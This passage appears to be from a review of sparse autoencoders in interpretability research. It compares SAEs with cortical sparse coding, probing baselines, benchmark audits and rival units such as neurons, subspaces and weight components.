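They also predicted the responses of human visual cortex from each kind of unit. Replacing a network's activations with its SAE code improved the prediction by 13.9 per cent for ResNet50 and 3.5 per cent for the transformer, although the SAEs were not trained on brain data. SAEs with random weights served as a control for the code's larger number of dimensions.

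However, when Longon and colleagues used one network's SAE code to predict the other's, the result was usually worse than predicting raw activations from raw activations. If both SAEs had recovered the same true features, the prediction should have been nearly perfect, because the two codes would have differed only in the order of their features. They attribute the result to reconstruction errors and redundant atoms, but acknowledge that an SAE's advantage may come from building new representations instead of undoing superposition.

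### Sparse autoencoders on neural recordings

The SAE treats a network's units as data, and some neuroscientists now treat real neurons the same way. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes one such method, DUNL, published in the journal *Neuron* in March 2025. DUNL models a neuron's activity over time as a sum of a few short response shapes, each occurring at certain moments with a certain strength. Its encoder is an optimisation algorithm unrolled into network layers, as in LISTA.

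Dopamine neurons, for instance, respond both to a stimulus's value and to its salience, or how much it stands out. DUNL separated these two components within single neurons on single trials, whereas the usual practice is to average over many trials. It also identified responses to individual whisker movements in the thalamus and to pulses of odour in olfactory cortex. Ba asks whether such components are the true ones, since a person still has to label them, and the same question remains open for SAEs on language models.

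Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, come closer to V1 but do not apply an SAE to its neurons directly. They took a transformer trained to decode what mice were seeing from calcium imaging of visual cortex, and trained an SAE with 192 units on its 64-dimensional activations. The mice watched gratings drifting in eight directions at five speeds. A typical SAE unit responded to 40 per cent of the conditions, compared with 90 per cent for a typical transformer unit. Decoding accuracy fell only slightly, from about 45 per cent to just over 40. Setting the SAE units for one property to zero impaired the decoding of that property. Because the SAE was trained on the transformer's activations, its selective units are not evidence about how V1 arranges its code.

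### Mixed selectivity

When a neuron is tuned to several things at once, neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. Liu and colleagues treat it as the same phenomenon as polysemanticity. If the brain mixes features for the same reason a toy network in superposition does, that is biological evidence for the fourth step.

But mixing can have a different purpose. Take two properties, x and y, each 0 or 1. In superposition, a neuron's response is a weighted sum such as x + 0.5y. Another neuron might respond only when both properties are present, giving a response of xy. No weighted sum of x and y alone can indicate whether exactly one property is present. Adding the xy neuron makes this possible, because x + y − 2xy is 1 when exactly one is present and 0 otherwise. Rigotti and colleagues argued in 2013 that nonlinear mixing of this kind helps the brain with complex tasks, because it lets simple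 readouts compute many different functions.

Mixing for this purpose adds dimensions, whereas superposition reduces the number needed. The combination xy is then a separate variable, which a dictionary with atoms only for x and y would miss. Finding neurons with mixed selectivity therefore does not show that a brain uses superposition. Longon and colleagues say it is uncertain whether brains use superposition, though they see hints of it in studies that found interpretable codes with dictionary learning.

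For artificial networks, the fourth step is a good first approximation in the descriptive sense. SAEs reconstruct much of the activation from a few atoms, but they handle curved and dense structure badly, which is evidence that the sum is incomplete and that its parts are not always single directions.

### Do the features help?

If SAE features are the variables a network computes with, they should make it easier to detect what the network represents and to change what it does. Researchers can test both predictions by comparing SAEs with methods that don't rely on any claim about natural units.

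In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. Each SAE probe was a simple classifier fitted to the coefficients of the atoms (16 or 128 in most tests) whose average activity differed most between the two answers. To imitate a practitioner's choice, they used validation data to pick the best method for each task, once with SAE probes among the options and once without.

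With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes were selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them as an option slightly lowered the final scores. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAE probes to have an advantage in harder conditions, where a set of ready-made concepts should prevent overfitting. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer rare, or flipped up to half of the labels. On average, SAEs gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

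They also tested probes on data that differed from the training data, and ordinary probes usually held up better. In one case that shows why, an atom for the phrase "living room" almost perfectly separated English sentences with and without the phrase, scoring 0.99 where 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.64 on French translations because the atom did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its label described it well for English text, but the atom responded to the wording rather than the meaning.

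Bricken and colleagues found that SAE probes had a slight advantage on one dataset when they used each atom's maximum activation over all the tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that these probes beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6 per cent of the datasets they tried. The share fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary probes also combined tokens, using a learned method.

The SAEs' one notable success was on a well-known grammar dataset, where an atom that responded to ungrammatical text disagreed with many of the labels. A vote of three language models classified a quarter of a sample of the labels as wrong. Logistic regression on the activations also revealed the bad labels, but the single atom was more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, probably because a classifier with one input has little capacity to fit the labelling errors.

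In 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion on a practical task, detecting harmful requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on harmful and harmless prompts, some disguised by jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past a model's refusals, and tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. Probes using a single SAE atom could not fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 atoms could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of that gap.

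Another result from Smith and colleagues bears more directly on natural units. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did significantly worse than one trained on the original activation, so the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent. They suggest that either the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the probe combines many concepts, or the concept exists and the SAE failed to learn it. They say it is unclear whether a set of "true concepts" exists. The team made research on SAEs a lower priority but kept them as a tool.

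These tests are less damaging to the fifth step than they look. A probe learns from labelled examples of the concept being tested, while an SAE receives no labels. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even the true features might give only a mild advantage over a linear probe. An SAE that fails to beat a probe may therefore still have the right units as its atoms, but if it loses information that a probe can find, its dictionary is incomplete.

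Interventions have given mixed results as well. Shi and colleagues report that, in a comparison by Wu and colleagues on 500 concepts, SAEs were not competitive with methods such as prompting and finetuning at steering a model's output. SAEs did better at identifying which parts of a network produce a behaviour. Marks and colleagues explained most of a small model's subject-verb agreement with about 100 SAE atoms, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. They also used the atoms to find and remove a spurious cue from a classifier. But the model broke down when they removed the reconstruction error from the explanation, so the atoms alone did not account for its behaviour.

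### What changed in 2026

Work in 2026 did more to improve the tests of SAEs than to strengthen the case for them. Shi and colleagues describe Chanin's audit of SAEBench, a widely used set of benchmarks. When Chanin repeatedly ran the same evaluation on a fixed dictionary, one score varied by 23 per cent. Another score ranked a dictionary made of true features, with their exact values, below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. Only 7 of 34 versions of the tests distinguished SAE variants better than chance. Many reported improvements between SAE designs may therefore be noise.

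The probing test on 113 datasets proved the most reliable measure apart from those of reconstruction. The negative results of 2025 relied on this test, which has held up better than several of the tests behind earlier positive results. Korznikov and colleagues' near-random dictionaries also weakened the evidence from interventions, because they matched trained SAEs at editing single attributes. Vafaii and colleagues' BeFOND did improve on Google's SAEs at both probing and editing, but the comparison was only among dictionaries.

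Other work found that directions accounting for little of the variance in a concept's vector can still strongly affect a model's output. Shi and colleagues summarise a report on the J-lens, a method that picks out directions using a linear approximation of the network's later computation. Sixteen of these directions typically accounted for 6 to 7 per cent of the variance of a concept's vector. Swapping that part for the matching part of another concept put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when the rest of the vector was swapped instead. Only a small fraction of the SAE atoms in the report pointed along such directions, and most of the others represented syntax and bookkeeping.

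The report used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication. If the result holds up, the fifth step has a weakness. Most of an SAE's score comes from reproducing the large parts of an activation, but the variables a network computes with may be among the small parts.

### Rival units

Single neurons are the oldest alternative. They need no training, so every analysis of a network starts from the same list, and the network's nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Some are quite specific, such as the French-text detectors that Gurnee and colleagues found in the Pythia models. Removing one raised the loss on French by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion. A neuron in a larger model can therefore be a good detector without having much effect on the loss. Chaudhary and Geiger found that neurons in GPT-2 small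 separated facts about geography better than SAE atoms did.

Researchers most often train SAEs on running sums of the outputs of many layers. No nonlinearity acts separately on each coordinate of such a sum, so its axes have no special status. Analyzing these activations therefore requires a unit other than the neuron.

Subspaces are a second alternative to atoms. They suit properties such as the day of the week, which seems to be represented on a circle. Engels and colleagues swapped the activations in the plane containing this circle between prompts in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and this reproduced most of the effect of swapping the whole layer. This is evidence that the plane is a unit in the computational sense, and seven separate atoms could not provide that evidence. Subspaces also do well as units in the convergent sense, because SAEs that learn different atoms often learn ones that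 occupy the same region.

There is no settled way to find groups of atoms that together represent a curved feature. Bhalla and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues review, tested five SAE designs on Llama-3.1-8B and found that each curved feature was spread over many more atoms than its dimensions required. Grouping atoms that were active together recovered sets for colours, days and temperatures, but grouping atoms with similar directions did not. A circle is also open to other interpretations, because compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features into a small space can produce one.

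Components of the weights differ from all of these because they describe the network's computation instead of its activations at one moment. The method splits each weight matrix into a sum of pieces of the form uvᵀ. Each piece measures how much of the direction v is in its input and writes that amount along u. The pieces are trained to add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input.

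In 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues applied a version of this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, of which between 6,500 and 7,000 were in use. The number stayed in that range when they allowed half as many pieces or up to four times as many. With transcoders, the number of active atoms grew with the size of the dictionary. We would expect a stable count if the pieces were natural units in the convergent sense, and SAEs have not produced one. However, a stable count does not guarantee that the pieces are the same each time.

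The computational evidence is weaker. Any pieces the method marks as unimportant should be removable, alone or together, without much effect on the output, but a deliberate search found combinations whose removal changed it drastically. The method is the most promising rival for the computational sense, but it is also the least tested. No one outside the project has audited it, and the largest model it has handled is tiny by current standards.

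### The reply that V1 only suggested the method

Someone who works with SAEs can answer that weak premises in the argument from V1 do not count against SAEs, because the analogy with cortex only suggested the method, and a method can be sound whatever inspired it. Barez and colleagues describe SAEs as built directly on decades of work in sparse coding, which is a historical claim.

The reply is correct, but it means that the match with simple cells no longer counts in their favour. At most, the V1 result shows that a sparsity penalty on natural data can find structure that other scientists had measured by other means. That is a reason to try the method on a network, but not to trust a particular atom, since the V1 comparison never tested atoms one by one.

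The method must then be judged by its results, and researchers who hoped it would do well have openly reported disappointing ones. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about the probing experiments, describes how SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers found a strong baseline. It concludes that there is not yet much evidence that SAEs are useful in their current form.

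The strongest results so far are in exploration, where researchers can't train a probe because they don't know in advance which concept to look for. With SAE probes, Smith and colleagues quickly found formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, such as endings in brackets, which an ordinary probe might have learned by mistake. They thought they could have found these differences without SAEs, given more time.

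Smith and colleagues also argue that a decent approximation of a model's true features could be enough for goals such as debugging a strange failure or detecting deception. An SAE that meets this standard is useful, but its atoms need not be natural units in any of the three senses. Defending the method this way therefore means giving up the fifth step of the argument.
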